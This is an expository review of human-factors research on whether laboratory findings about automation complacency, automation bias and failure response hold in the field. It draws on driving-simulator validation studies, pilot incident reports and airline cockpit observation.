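# Do Laboratory Findings on Human Use of Automation Hold in the Field?

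## What it means for a laboratory result to hold in the field

Automation is machinery or software that does part of a job a person would otherwise do. Where safety is at stake, a person usually supervises it. Two pilots monitor the autopilot that flies their aircraft. A radiologist reads a mammogram on which a computer has marked suspicious spots. The control room crew in a nuclear power station monitors the automatic systems and steps in if they stop working. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, have run experiments on such arrangements for decades, and three effects come up repeatedly.

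Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little to catch its failures, usually while busy with other tasks. The term refers only to behavior, so a pilot who distrusts the autopilot but hardly looks at it is complacent.

Automation bias means using an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong automated instruction or recommendation. It overlaps considerably with complacency, since someone who never looks at a gauge because no alarm has sounded fits both descriptions.

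The third effect is poor failure response. When automation fails, people who have only been watching it may be slow to detect the failure, diagnose it and take over, or may do so wrongly. Researchers disagree about whether the problem grows as the machine does more of the work.

Much of the evidence comes from laboratories because an experimenter can decide when the automation will fail, and therefore knows what a participant should have noticed. But a participant may meet several failures in an hour, while a professional may go years without one, and missing a failure in the laboratory has no serious consequences. Professionals also have training and colleagues, and they risk losing their licences. An effect found in the laboratory could therefore disappear, shrink or grow in the field.

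### Absolute and relative validity

The vocabulary for sorting these outcomes comes largely from research on driving simulators. In 1982 Blaauw had inexperienced and experienced drivers control their speed and steering on a straight road, both in a simulator at the Institute for Perception TNO in the Netherlands and in a car fitted with recording equipment. The simulator's cab did not move, so drivers saw motion without feeling it. Blaauw sometimes instructed drivers to drive accurately and sometimes let them choose how accurately to drive.

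Blaauw judged the simulator by two standards. Absolute validity means the laboratory gives the same numerical values as the field, such as miss rates or response times. Relative validity means the laboratory gives the same direction or ordering of effects, though the values differ. Speed control met both standards. Steering met only the relative one, because drivers wandered more within their lane in the simulator than on the road. Blaauw attributed this to the motionless cab. Drivers could easily see the car rotate, but they were worse at perceiving sideways movement when they could not feel it.

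The simulator also separated novices from experienced drivers more sharply than the road did. This makes it easier to detect whether experience matters at all, but it exaggerates how much experience matters on the road.

The steering finding applied to this simulator at one stage of its development, not to simulators in general. In an earlier progress report on the simulator, *De voertuigsimulator van IZF TNO*, Blaauw, van der Horst and Godthelp had found that steering differed from real driving in both relative and absolute terms, and they recommended bringing the simulator's dynamics closer to the car's. According to Blana (1996), in *Driving simulator validation studies*, two other researchers repeated the 1982 experiment in 1995, after TNO had replaced the simulator's scale model of the road with computer graphics, and this time lane keeping matched lane keeping on the road for both groups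 of drivers. Blana also found that some of the institute's other validation studies claimed absolute validity for a measure such as speed while others claimed only relative validity for the same measure, and concluded that nobody could generalise from one study to the next.

Researchers also disagree about what relative validity requires. Blaauw required only the same order and direction. *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance in fixed and moving base* (Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues, 2015) notes that some later researchers also required the differences between conditions to have the same magnitude. That requirement is meaningful only if researchers specify the scale on which they compare the differences.

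An example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. Suppose people search for faults, sometimes with an aid that has failed to flag them and sometimes with no aid.

| Invented figures | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Faults missed with the aid | 40% | 8% |
| Faults missed without it | 10% | 2% |
| Difference | 30 percentage points | 6 percentage points |
| Ratio of miss rates | 4 | 4 |
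| Ratio of the odds of a miss | 6.0 | 4.3 |

People miss four times as many faults with the aid in both settings, so the laboratory result holds exactly as a ratio. The difference in miss rates, however, shrinks to a fifth of its laboratory size. For every thousand faults of this kind, there would be 300 extra misses at the laboratory rates, but there are 60 in the field. Comparing the odds (misses divided by catches), as many standard statistical models do for yes-or-no outcomes, gives a result between these two. None of the miss rates carries over, so absolute validity fails whichever measure is used. Whether relative validity holds in the stricter sense depends on which row of the table is used. Blaauw's looser definition is met in every row, but a field result of 3% against 2% would also meet it, so meeting it shows little about the size of the effect.

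Klüver and colleagues adopted the stricter definition, and their study shows how researchers can end up choosing a scale for technical reasons. They compared driving in five simulator set-ups at the carmaker Daimler with driving on a German motorway. Each of the 310 participants drove in only one of the six settings, following a car travelling at 90 km/h while tuning a radio, placing a phone call, entering an address and doing two other tasks on the dashboard system. The researchers recorded how much each driver weaved within the lane, how much the gap to the car in front varied, and how long each task took. They took logarithms because the raw measurements did not suit their statistical model. Equal differences on a logarithmic scale are equal ratios, so they were testing whether the ratios between tasks were the same in every setting.

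Klüver and colleagues concluded that all five simulators had relative validity on all three measures, meaning that effects broadly went in the same direction as on the road. But their estimates, converted back from logarithms, put weaving 30% to 44% higher in the three fixed-base simulators than on the road. In the two simulators with a moving cab, weaving was within about 10% of the road value, slightly lower in one and slightly higher in the other. The gap to the car in front varied about 1.5 times as much as on the road in the moving simulators and roughly twice as much in the fixed ones. The difference from the road may have arisen because participants on the motorway stayed closer to the lead car to stop other drivers from cutting in.

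Two details complicate the favourable verdict. First, the pattern of task times across tasks differed significantly between settings. Klüver and colleagues set this aside because it explained less than 1% of the variation. That is defensible, but the standard is lenient, because the tasks differed so much in length that this alone accounted for about 95% of the variation and left little for anything else to explain. By the same standard they called task time absolutely valid, with some hesitation, in three simulators where tasks took 10% to 14% longer than on the road. Second, older participants, especially older women, weaved more than the rest in the fixed-base simulators, while on the road age and sex made almost no difference. A study using those simulators would have ranked dashboard tasks correctly but found an age effect that was not present on the road.

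### Why finding no difference proves little

Researchers often claim absolute validity because a statistical test found no significant difference between simulator and road. This is weak evidence, since a nonsignificant result can mean either that the two settings agree or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect a difference. Groeger and Murphy make this point in *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* about an earlier review of 33 validation attempts. Only six had shown absolute validity, all in the sense of finding no reliable difference.

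Small samples are normal in this literature. The twelve studies that Blana compared had 20 participants on average, and the smallest had seven. Blana borrows an example from aviation. With enough data, an error of 0.001 radians per second in an aircraft's pitch rate may be statistically significant even though no engineer would care about it, but with too little data, an error a hundred times larger, which any experienced test pilot would call crucial, may not be.

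Klüver and colleagues, for example, found no significant difference in weaving between one of Daimler's moving simulators and the road, and inferred absolute validity. Their best estimate was that drivers weaved about 10% more in the simulator. The standard error they report implies a 95% confidence interval from 1% less weaving than on the road to 21% more. The data are therefore compatible with perfect agreement, but also with a difference that might well matter to a car designer.

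An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two settings give the same result. Before looking at the data, the researcher names a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The test then checks whether the data rule out a true difference beyond the margin in either direction, usually by checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside it. A small, noisy study has a wide interval, so it fails this test even though it would have passed the ordinary one. For the simulator just described, the 90% interval runs from about 1% to 19% more weaving than on the road. With a margin of 20% the simulator counts as equivalent to the road, and with a margin of 10% it does not. The researcher must choose the margin and defend it on practical grounds, because the test cannot determine which margin is right.

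The same reversal affects the precautions researchers take against false findings. Klüver and colleagues used a stricter threshold for significance because they were making several comparisons. This is good practice when the aim is to show a difference, but it also makes agreement easier to show. Their other moving simulator, where drivers weaved about 10% less than on the road, would have counted as different under the ordinary threshold. A team whose work Blana reviews recognized the problem in 1986 and loosened its threshold to 0.10, reasoning that missing a real discrepancy would be worse than reporting a spurious one.

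Simulators have a mixed record even by lenient standards. The *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covered 44 direct comparisons with real driving. About half of the simulators reached absolute or relative validity, and a third reached neither. More realistic simulators were not reliably more valid.

### Taking back control from an automated car

These comparisons concern ordinary driving, and there is less evidence on automation. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017), a thesis chapter on work with Victoria Banks and Neville Stanton, reports one of the few direct tests. It examined how long drivers take to resume control when an automated car prompts them to. Twelve drivers took a Tesla Model S with Autopilot along two English motorways. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a display and a computer voice either prompted them to take control or announced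 that automation was available. Drivers in a fixed-base simulator received the same prompts. There was no emergency, and all the drivers were told to comply only when they felt it was safe.

The median time to take back control was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road. Handing control to the car took 4.20 seconds in the simulator and 3.18 on the road. The slowest driver to resume control needed almost 26 seconds in the simulator and just over 15 on the road. Eriksson concluded that the simulator lacked absolute validity but that the evidence for relative validity was strong, citing correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 between simulator and road times.

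Those correlations mean less than they seem to. The two settings had different drivers. Eriksson paired them by sex, age and experience, discarded responses at random until both drivers in each pair had the same number, pooled the times for each setting and sorted both lists from fastest to slowest. Any two lists sorted this way rise together, so a high correlation is nearly certain. The figures show that the times had a similar spread in both settings, with most bunched together and a few very slow, but not that a driver who is slow in the simulator is slow on the road.

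These results also do not show relative validity, which means that an effect found in the simulator reappears on the road. Only one comparison was possible in both settings, between taking control and giving it up. The median time for taking control was longer in the simulator but a tenth of a second shorter on the road, a difference that may be noise. A more informative comparison came from the simulator, where drivers who were reading a magazine when the request came took about a second and a half longer to resume control. The road drive had no reading task, so it remained unknown whether that delay is the same size in real traffic, or occurs there at all.

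The shorter times on the road also have several possible causes. Simulator drivers had to find a button on a touch screen, while Tesla drivers could press the brake, turn the wheel or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers had also completed extra training for insurance purposes and already knew systems such as adaptive cruise control. Eriksson acknowledges all this but still attributes most of the difference to the real road, because earlier studies without automation found differences of similar size. That may be right, but the study's design cannot show whether it is. The automation also never failed, so the study provides only indirect evidence about how drivers respond to failures.

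Using the same people in both settings removes some of these doubts. In *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed*, Knapper, Christoph and colleagues (2015) had 16 drivers complete a route near The Hague twice in a real car and twice in a simulated copy of the route. Speeds differed between the two, but finding the way and talking on the phone changed speed in the same direction in both. This agreement is between averages, so it doesn't show whether individual drivers perform similarly in both settings. Groeger and Murphy had 30 drivers complete a road test with a professional assessor and drives in two simulators. Performance in the two simulators agreed closely but bore little relation to the errors the assessor noted on the road. An airline or hospital that wants to predict which staff will miss a failure would need agreement at the level of individuals,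 which appears to be the hardest kind to get.

### What each kind of field evidence can show

Researchers in aviation, medicine and process control seldom have a field test that matches a laboratory experiment. They usually have to compare the experiment with evidence gathered for another purpose, and each type of evidence has its own gaps.

An incident report is an account of an unsafe event, often written voluntarily by the person involved. It can show that an error psychologists produced in a laboratory also happens at work, and it can describe the circumstances in detail, including what the person was thinking. Incident reports cannot show how often an error happens. If fifty pilots report that they overlooked a wrong autopilot setting, the lapse may have occurred on one flight in a thousand or one in a million, because the reports do not include the total number of flights or the number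 of lapses that went unreported. The reports are also a biased sample, since people report what they noticed, what frightened them and what they feel safe admitting. Complacency is especially hard to study this way, because a person who failed to look at an instrument may never learn that there was something to see, and nobody reports the same inattention when the automation works.

In line observation, a trained observer records normal work, for instance from the jumpseat of an airline cockpit. Because the total number of observed flights is known, the observer can report how often crews skipped a check. Automation failures, however, are rare. If a certain failure occurs once in 10,000 flight hours, observers have about a one in ten chance of seeing it in 1,000 hours. Observation can therefore measure how people monitor automation that works, but it provides very little evidence of how they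 cope when it fails.

People may also behave differently when an observer is present. Knapper and colleagues discarded the first two kilometres of every road drive so that drivers could get used to being watched, and they warn that drivers may adapt their style to what they think the observer would like. This concern applies not only to line observation but also to much of what is counted as field data in the driving studies. Participants in an instrumented car know that they are in an experiment, often with the experimenter in the back seat. Only one of the twelve studies that Blana compared used ordinary road users as its standard. Page (2016), in *Improving Experimental Methods*, addressed this by comparing volunteers, both in a simulator and in an instrumented car, with members of the public at stop-controlled intersections who had not signed up for any study.

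Recorded operational data come from flight recorders, alarm logs and similar systems that run all the time. They capture every event of a given type with exact timing, whether or not anyone would have reported it. Eriksson cites data from Google, whose test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond to 272 failures of self-driving prototypes on public roads. The average in the experiments Eriksson reviewed was 2.96 seconds. The difference between laboratory and field may not explain the whole gap, because Google's drivers were professionals whose only job was to watch the car. The recordings also don't show what a person saw or intended. When a pilot does not follow a warning, the data alone don't show whether the pilot missed it or looked out of the window and judged it false. Video helps a little. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea* reports an analysis of footage from an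 earlier Tesla study on the open road, done to find behaviour that might compromise safety.

In a field trial, researchers introduce an automated aid into real work, ideally assigning it at random, and compare the results with those of work done in the usual way. Trials provide stronger evidence than any other field method that the aid caused a change. However, a trial normally measures only the net effect of good and bad advice. A diagnostic aid could lead doctors into commission errors every week and still improve care overall, and the trial would correctly show a benefit without revealing the errors. Researchers also cannot plant dangerous failures in an aircraft carrying passengers or in a patient's treatment, so trials rarely test failure response.

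All four methods depend on someone knowing the right answer. In an experiment the researcher knows about the fault because they put it there, but in the field someone has to discover it afterwards, and often nobody does. An overlooked tumour enters the statistics only if a later scan or biopsy reveals it, and a wrong drug dose that did no harm may never be noticed. Field counts of misses therefore tend to be too low, so a laboratory miss rate can look inflated when part of the discrepancy comes from undercounting in the field. Radiologists, who are better placed than most professionals to check their readings, use the term "laboratory effect" for differences between how they read test cases and how they read in the clinic.

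### How often laboratory and field agree in psychology

Psychologists have tried to work out how far laboratory findings in general can be trusted to hold in the field. The Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab* describes the two main attempts. In 1999, Craig Anderson and colleagues used 21 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) to compare laboratory and field results on 38 topics, and found a lot of agreement. Greg Mitchell repeated the exercise in 2012 with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. Agreement was again high overall, but in 30 comparisons, about one in seven, the effect in the field was in the opposite direction to the effect in the laboratory.

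Agreement between laboratory and field results varied widely between branches of psychology. It was by far the closest in industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, and the overall correlation dropped considerably without that branch. Agreement was weaker in social psychology, which supplied most of the reversals. Mitchell suggests that workplace researchers try to reproduce the tasks and surroundings of a job, whereas social psychologists more often try to provoke a feeling or a thought by any means that works. He concludes that one has to judge generalisation "finding by finding, setting by setting".

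Experiments on automation mostly follow the workplace tradition, with tasks modelled on cockpits, radar screens and control panels, so one might guess by analogy that their results hold in the field better than most. The correlations in these surveys measure only a form of relative validity across topics, so they would still be perfect if every effect in the field were exactly half its laboratory size.

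## Complacency in multitask experiments and in pilots' incident reports

Much of the later laboratory work on complacency builds on two experiments that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) described in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a simplified flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had published a short account of what appears to be the first experiment in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, which gives more detail on the procedure.

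Twenty-four adults aged 19 to 43 did three tasks at once on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and supervised a computer that monitored four engine gauges. The gauges' pointers normally wavered around the middle of the scale. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, a pointer shifted off centre to indicate a fault. The computer usually detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected it within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on and only the pointer showed the fault. The participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to press the right key before the gauge reset itself.

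For half the participants, the automation caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, and the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes.

The experimenters asked participants for some neglect of the gauges, which matters for interpreting the results. They said that the computer would look after the gauges, so participants should concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. But they also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

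In the first block the two groups did not differ reliably. In every later block, people whose automation varied in reliability caught more of its failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. Summaries of the experiment usually give average detection rates of 82% for the variable group and 33% for the constant group. After the automation shut down completely, the constant group improved but still did not catch up. The groups did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so catching more failures did not appear to hurt performance on the other tasks.

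Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that consistent automation would make people complacent, on the theory that people stop questioning a device that always behaves the same way. They were surprised to find that the level of reliability made no difference, since people did about as well with constant 87.5% reliability as with constant 56.25%. But each of these groups probably had only six people. Each person in the high-reliability group also had only two failures to catch per block, and so could score only 0%, 50% or 100%.

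*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) describes a replication of the experiment with 24 new participants. People whose automation had constant, high reliability again detected the fewest failures, but this time they did worse than every other group, including the one with constant, low reliability. The evidence that people monitor automation poorly when its reliability is constant and high is therefore stronger than the evidence that constancy alone is the cause. This uncertainty matters less for aviation than for the theory, because the reliability of cockpit automation is both constant and far higher than 87.5%.

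### One task, or one failure

In their other experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the joystick and fuel tasks. With only the gauges to monitor, people caught nearly all the failures, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability varied. In an earlier study from the US Federal Aviation Administration, *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) looked for complacency in people who had only a simulated radar display to watch, and also found none. In these experiments, people who had automation to rely on neglected it only when other work competed for their attention.

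The frequency of failures is a more serious obstacle to applying the result to aircraft. Even the better automation in the 1993 study missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, a rate no airline would accept. Molloy and Parasuraman addressed this problem in 1996 by having the automation fail only once in a session. People were less likely to catch the failure when they had the other tasks to do than when they only monitored the gauges, and less likely to catch it late in the session than early. The effect therefore does not depend on frequent failures. But participants in a monitoring experiment still have more reason than pilots to expect a failure. Experiments have since found complacency in experienced operators too, which removes the objection that it affects only novices.

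The effect also does not seem to require any particular attitude in people, such as smugness or overconfidence. In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) built a computer model of a human operator out of simple connected units. The model has no attitudes, but it reproduced the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability and the influence of task complexity.

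### What pilots report

Laboratory researchers took the word "complacency" from aviation. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects incident reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. Analysts classify the reports using a set of codes, and complacency was one of the codes for human behaviour. Parasuraman and colleagues, citing a 1976 NASA report by Billings and colleagues, note that the coding manual defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

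That definition covers more than the experiments measured. It includes a state of mind (self-satisfaction), its possible effect on behaviour (non-vigilance) and a judgement that the person's assumption was unjustified. An analyst has to infer all of this from a short narrative, usually written by someone who already knows how the event turned out.

Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues, in *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, examined what crews had failed to watch instead of using the code. They drew about 800 reports that airline crews had submitted between February 1992 and February 1996, and analysed the first 200 that met their criteria. They defined a monitoring error as a failure to keep adequate track of the aircraft's path, its automation or its other systems. They excluded problems with monitoring radio and cockpit communication, which earlier studies had covered.

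In 64 of the 200 reports, the crew had failed to monitor the automation adequately. Some of these cases closely resemble the laboratory experiments. One crew set the autopilot to descend to 24,000 feet by a certain point, but the aircraft did not descend, and the pilot did not check whether it had. Another pilot, relying on the autopilot while reviewing charts during a climb, let the aircraft slow to within a few knots of a stall. The other pilot on board might have noticed the low speed but was making an announcement to the passengers.

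In many of the reports, however, the automation worked properly and carried out an instruction that the crew had not meant to give, whereas in the experiments it broke down. Of the 64 reports, 46 concerned settings that the pilots had chosen themselves, such as a wrong altitude, and 47 concerned the mode the automation was in (a report could involve both). Better monitoring would help with either kind of failure, but someone checking for a wrong setting has to remember what the setting should be, while someone looking at a gauge need only see that the pointer is off centre.

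In 60% of the reports, the crew had two or more other flight-related tasks around the time of the error. In 28% they had one, and the remaining 12% of reports mentioned none. The most common task, in 52 reports, was programming the flight management system, the computer that holds the route. Sumwalt and colleagues had expected busy crews to monitor less well, but were surprised that 40% of the errors happened with one other task or none. They concluded that monitoring errors are not confined to periods of high workload.

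That conclusion is sound, though pilots may not mention everything they were doing. The figures cannot show whether a high workload makes monitoring errors more likely, because nobody knows how often crews have two or more tasks when nothing goes wrong. If crews were that busy for 30% of flight time, errors would be 3.5 times as frequent per hour in busy periods as in quiet ones. At 60%, workload would make no difference, and at 75%, errors would be less frequent in busy periods. Line observation can measure how much of the time crews are that busy. The finding that 76% of the errors began while the aircraft was climbing, descending or about to descend has a similar limitation, because crews have more altitudes to comply with at those times and so more chances to miss one.

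Only 24 of the 200 reports cited boredom, complacency or over-reliance on automation as a contributing factor, slightly fewer than cited fatigue, stress or illness. Pilots may be unaware of their own inattention or reluctant to admit it, so this count does not show that complacency was rare. Among the 187 reports that identified how the error came to light, air traffic control noticed it in 84, the crew in 100 and an onboard warning in 23, with some overlap. Sumwalt and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate how common monitoring errors are, even within ASRS.

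The reports are no better as evidence that automation caused the lapses. They all describe monitoring errors, so there is no comparison group of flights that went well. Crews in older cockpits with conventional dials also missed descents, because they either forgot the instruction or relied on the simpler automation they had.

### Comparing two generations of aircraft

Wilson and Funk (1998), in *The Effect of Automation on the Frequency of Task Prioritization Errors*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing reports from highly automated and older aircraft. They randomly selected 210 ASRS reports for each aircraft generation, 70 from each of three two-year periods between 1988 and 1993. All the reports concerned the descent or approach of two-pilot airliners of medium-large size or above. They mixed the reports and removed the fields that identified the aircraft so that the analyst would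 not know which generation a report came from, although the narratives sometimes revealed it.

The analyst looked for task prioritisation errors, in which a crew attends to something less important while something more important goes wrong. Pilots learn a standard order of priorities: fly the aircraft, navigate, communicate, then manage the systems. A crew that let the aircraft drift from its altitude while talking on the radio would have made this kind of error. The category is related to complacency but broader, because a crew might neglect the altitude for reasons other than trust in the autopilot.

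| Reports containing a prioritisation error | Advanced aircraft | Traditional aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1989 (70 reports each) | 13 | 7 |
| 1990–1991 (70 reports each) | 11 | 5 |
| 1992–1993 (70 reports each) | 4 | 3 |
| All years (210 reports each) | 28 (13.3%) | 15 (7.1%) |

The difference is in the direction the laboratory work suggests, but the evidence for it is weak. Wilson and Funk calculated a p-value of 0.036 with a chi-square test. With the continuity correction that some statisticians recommend for tables of this kind, the value is about 0.053, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The share of reports with an error was 1.9 times as high for the advanced aircraft, but the 95% confidence interval runs from barely above 1 to about 3.4. The difference was not significant in any single period, as one would expect with a third of the data.

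Errors also became less common over time, and by 1992–1993 the two generations of aircraft were almost level. Wilson and Funk acknowledge that pilots may have been getting used to the new aircraft, in which case the excess came from novelty rather than automation itself. Better training is another possibility. By contrast, the laboratory effect appears after some time with the automation, although a two-hour experiment is hard to compare with five years of airline operations.

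The percentages are also shares of reports, not of flights. Suppose that both generations of aircraft produced 15 prioritisation errors in the same number of flights, but that the advanced aircraft prevented so many other errors that their pilots filed only 112 reports instead of 210. The share would then be 13.4% for the advanced aircraft and 7.1% for the older ones, almost exactly what Wilson and Funk found, without any increase in prioritisation errors. This is plausible because automation does remove some older kinds of error, such as drifting off a heading while flying by hand. The study provides weak evidence that automation changes the mix of errors that pilots report, and does not show how often pilots make those errors.

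### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

A more basic objection is that missing a failure does not prove complacency, in either the experiments or the reports. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, raised it in a 2000 paper with Toshiyuki Inagaki and again in 2003. A person with several things to watch cannot watch all of them continuously, and so will miss some events even with the best possible division of attention. To prove complacency, researchers have to work out how often the person should have looked and show that the person looked less often than that.

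Suppose an operator's other tasks leave time to look at a gauge once every 4.3 seconds. If each fault shows for only two seconds, the operator will miss slightly more than half of them even while doing everything right. If each fault shows for ten seconds, as in the 1993 experiment, the operator will have at least two chances to see it, and a miss becomes harder to excuse.

Bagheri and Jamieson applied this test to their replication, in which they had tracked participants' eye movements. They assumed that a person can look at one task at a time and makes at most one look per second. They then needed to know how performance on each task depends on how often someone looks at it, so they had people look at a single task at fixed intervals, paced by a metronome. From the results they fitted a cost curve for each task, running from 1 for never looking to 0 for looking all the time. The best strategy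 minimises the total cost

C = C₁(x) + C₂(y) + C₃(z), with x + y + z ≤ 1,

where x, y and z are the looks per second at the gauges, the joystick task and the fuel task. The solution was x = 0.232, y = 0.651 and z = 0.117, which means looking at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, at the joystick task every 1.5 seconds and at the fuel every 8.5 seconds. It was nearly the same for reliable and unreliable automation, because a failure is visible for ten seconds however rare it is.

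People using automation whose reliability was constant and high looked at the gauges significantly less than the other groups, and their monitoring was significantly worse than the optimum. These findings are much better evidence of complacency than a low detection rate. But these people monitored more efficiently as the experiment went on, and by the eighth of the twelve blocks they were doing about as well as everyone else. Bagheri and Jamieson took this improvement as evidence against complacency, which researchers expect to grow with exposure to reliable automation.

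Whether these participants were complacent depends on the definition. If complacency means checking too little to catch failures, they were complacent for more than an hour and then largely stopped being so. Their detection rate remained lower than the other groups' even after their monitoring had recovered, which is a bigger problem for the original experiment. Parasuraman and colleagues had only detection rates in 1993, and anyone with only those rates here would have concluded that the participants were still neglecting the gauges.

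The optimum also depends on a judgement about how much each missed failure matters. In the model, missing both failures in a block with two carries the same penalty as missing all seven in a block with seven. If every missed failure carried the same penalty, people with reliable automation ought to look somewhat less often, and part of their apparent neglect would be sensible. Bagheri and Jamieson make a similar point, noting that these participants more often looked and found nothing.

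Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame that the word "complacency" carries. In a passage that the consultancy Aerossurance quotes in its article *Complacency*, they argue that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, went further, using complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday label that passes for a scientific explanation. In their view, saying that a crew missed a wrong setting because they were complacent only renames the event. The explanation also cannot be refuted, since any missed signal can count as further evidence for it.

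Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to this line of criticism in 2008. They argued that a large body of experiments supports the related concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on). Their main point was that researchers can measure these things separately from performance, so the concepts do more than redescribe a good or bad outcome. The same defence works for complacency when researchers record where people look. In Bagheri and Jamieson's study, for example, the eye movements could have contradicted the diagnosis of complacency and, in the researchers' opinion, partly did.

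The defence does not extend to incident reports, which contain no independent measure of attention. In one of Wilson and Funk's examples, a captain was telling passengers about a delay when he noticed that the autopilot had begun to descend from 35,000 feet without permission from air traffic control. The aircraft had already lost 400 feet, and the altitude warning had not sounded because the selected altitude had changed too. Wilson and Funk's rule classifies this as a prioritisation error, because the captain was communicating while the altitude was wrong. But at a descent rate of 1,000 feet a minute, losing 400 feet takes 24 seconds. To call the captain complacent, one would need to know whether he should check the altitude more often than that while the first officer is flying, and one cannot determine that from the report.

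## Monitoring observed on airline flights

An airline's procedures specify what pilots must check, when, and what they must say aloud. This provides a rough standard for how often a crew should check, which incident reports don't. An observer in the cockpit can therefore count the checks that crews skip, including on flights where nothing goes wrong.

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports such counts from 60 flights at three airlines, two of them American. Berman, an airline pilot, watched every flight from the jumpseat. Thirty-nine of the flights were part of a line operations safety audit (LOSA), a programme in which observers on regular flights record hazards, errors and how crews deal with them. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) trace the programme to a University of Texas project, whose researchers assumed that crews make errors every day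 and that what matters is how crews manage them. *Models of threat, error, and CRM in flight operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) describes a rule that no crew is put at risk by anything the observer sees.

Berman recorded every observable deviation from the airline's operations manual or aviation regulations, however minor. He included deviations that circumstances may have forced on the crew, and did not try to separate slips from deliberate shortcuts because he usually could not tell them apart. A deviation in this study is therefore not always an error, since a pilot who delays a routine call to listen to air traffic control has deviated but is probably right to do so.

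Berman counted 899 deviations under this definition, an average of 15 per flight, with a range from 1 to 38. Of these, 194 concerned checklists, 391 concerned monitoring, and 314 concerned what Dismukes and Berman call primary procedures, meaning flying, navigating, communicating, planning and setting up the aircraft. They estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of opportunities, since a single flight involves hundreds of required actions. The rate differed greatly between tasks, however, as the most common monitoring deviation shows.

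### The call at 1,000 feet to go

The monitoring pilot has to call out when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from the altitude at which it should level off. An automatic chime sounds at about the same moment. Crews omitted the call, or made it only after the chime, 137 times. Dismukes and Berman estimate that this was about a third of the occasions that required the call.

The call is partly a check on the automation. If the pilots have set the wrong altitude, the chime may not sound when it should, and a pilot who waits for it will have nothing to prompt the call. Waiting for the chime thus resembles complacency in the multitask experiments. Dismukes and Berman suggest complacency as one cause, but they also point out that pilots have only a few seconds to make the call and are often busy with other things at that time. They did not compare these cockpits with ones that lack a chime, so the study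 cannot separate the two explanations.

The other monitoring deviations were 74 further late or missing calls, 113 omitted verifications (for example, a captain who did not confirm the altitude that the first officer had just set) and 67 occasions when a pilot was not watching the aircraft's state or position. The last figure is probably too low, because Berman used the direction of pilots' heads to judge where they were looking and could not tell when a pilot faced an instrument without reading it.

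In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, a shorter account of the study, Berman and Dismukes (2010) write that pilots often looked elsewhere as the aircraft began to turn or level off, usually with the autopilot flying. They take this as a sign of over-reliance. But a US government audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, cites a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimate that automation is in use for 90% of flight time, so most lapses would happen under automation even if it had no effect on attention. Showing an effect would require comparing the rate of lapses per turn or level-off with the autopilot on and with it off.

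### Who caught what

When a deviation occurred, Berman noted whether anyone corrected it. The proportion varied enormously.

| Deviation | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| **All monitoring** | 391 | 22 (6%) |
| Callout late or omitted | 211 | 12 (6%) |
| Verification omitted | 113 | 1 (1%) |
| Not watching aircraft state or position | 67 | 9 (13%) |
| **All checklist use** | 194 | 28 (14%) |
| **All primary procedures** (selected types below) | 314 | 111 (35%) |
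| Autopilot control panel | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| Aircraft systems set wrongly | 62 | 32 (52%) |
| Flight management system | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Planning for contingencies | 57 | 3 (5%) |
| **Total** | 899 | 161 (18%) |

The two pilots caught 129 of the 161, or 14% of all deviations. Air traffic controllers caught 17, and Berman caught 11, because an observer in the jumpseat has to speak up when safety is at stake. In one case, a first officer had swapped the digits of a heading while the captain taxied onto the runway, and neither pilot noticed.

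The low figure for monitoring is less alarming than it looks, because some pilots may have noticed a colleague's deviation and kept quiet. Berman could not tell these cases from those in which the pilot missed the deviation. Once the moment for a callout has passed, there is little left to correct, so the other pilot may see no point in mentioning the omission. In simulator research that Dismukes and Berman cite, pilots most often said they had not challenged an error because they thought it too minor to need action, and the second most common reason was that they had not noticed it.

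Crews made 58 deviations in using the autopilot panel and the flight management system, about one per flight, and someone caught 30 of them. These figures indicate how common wrong settings were, which the pilots' incident reports could not show.

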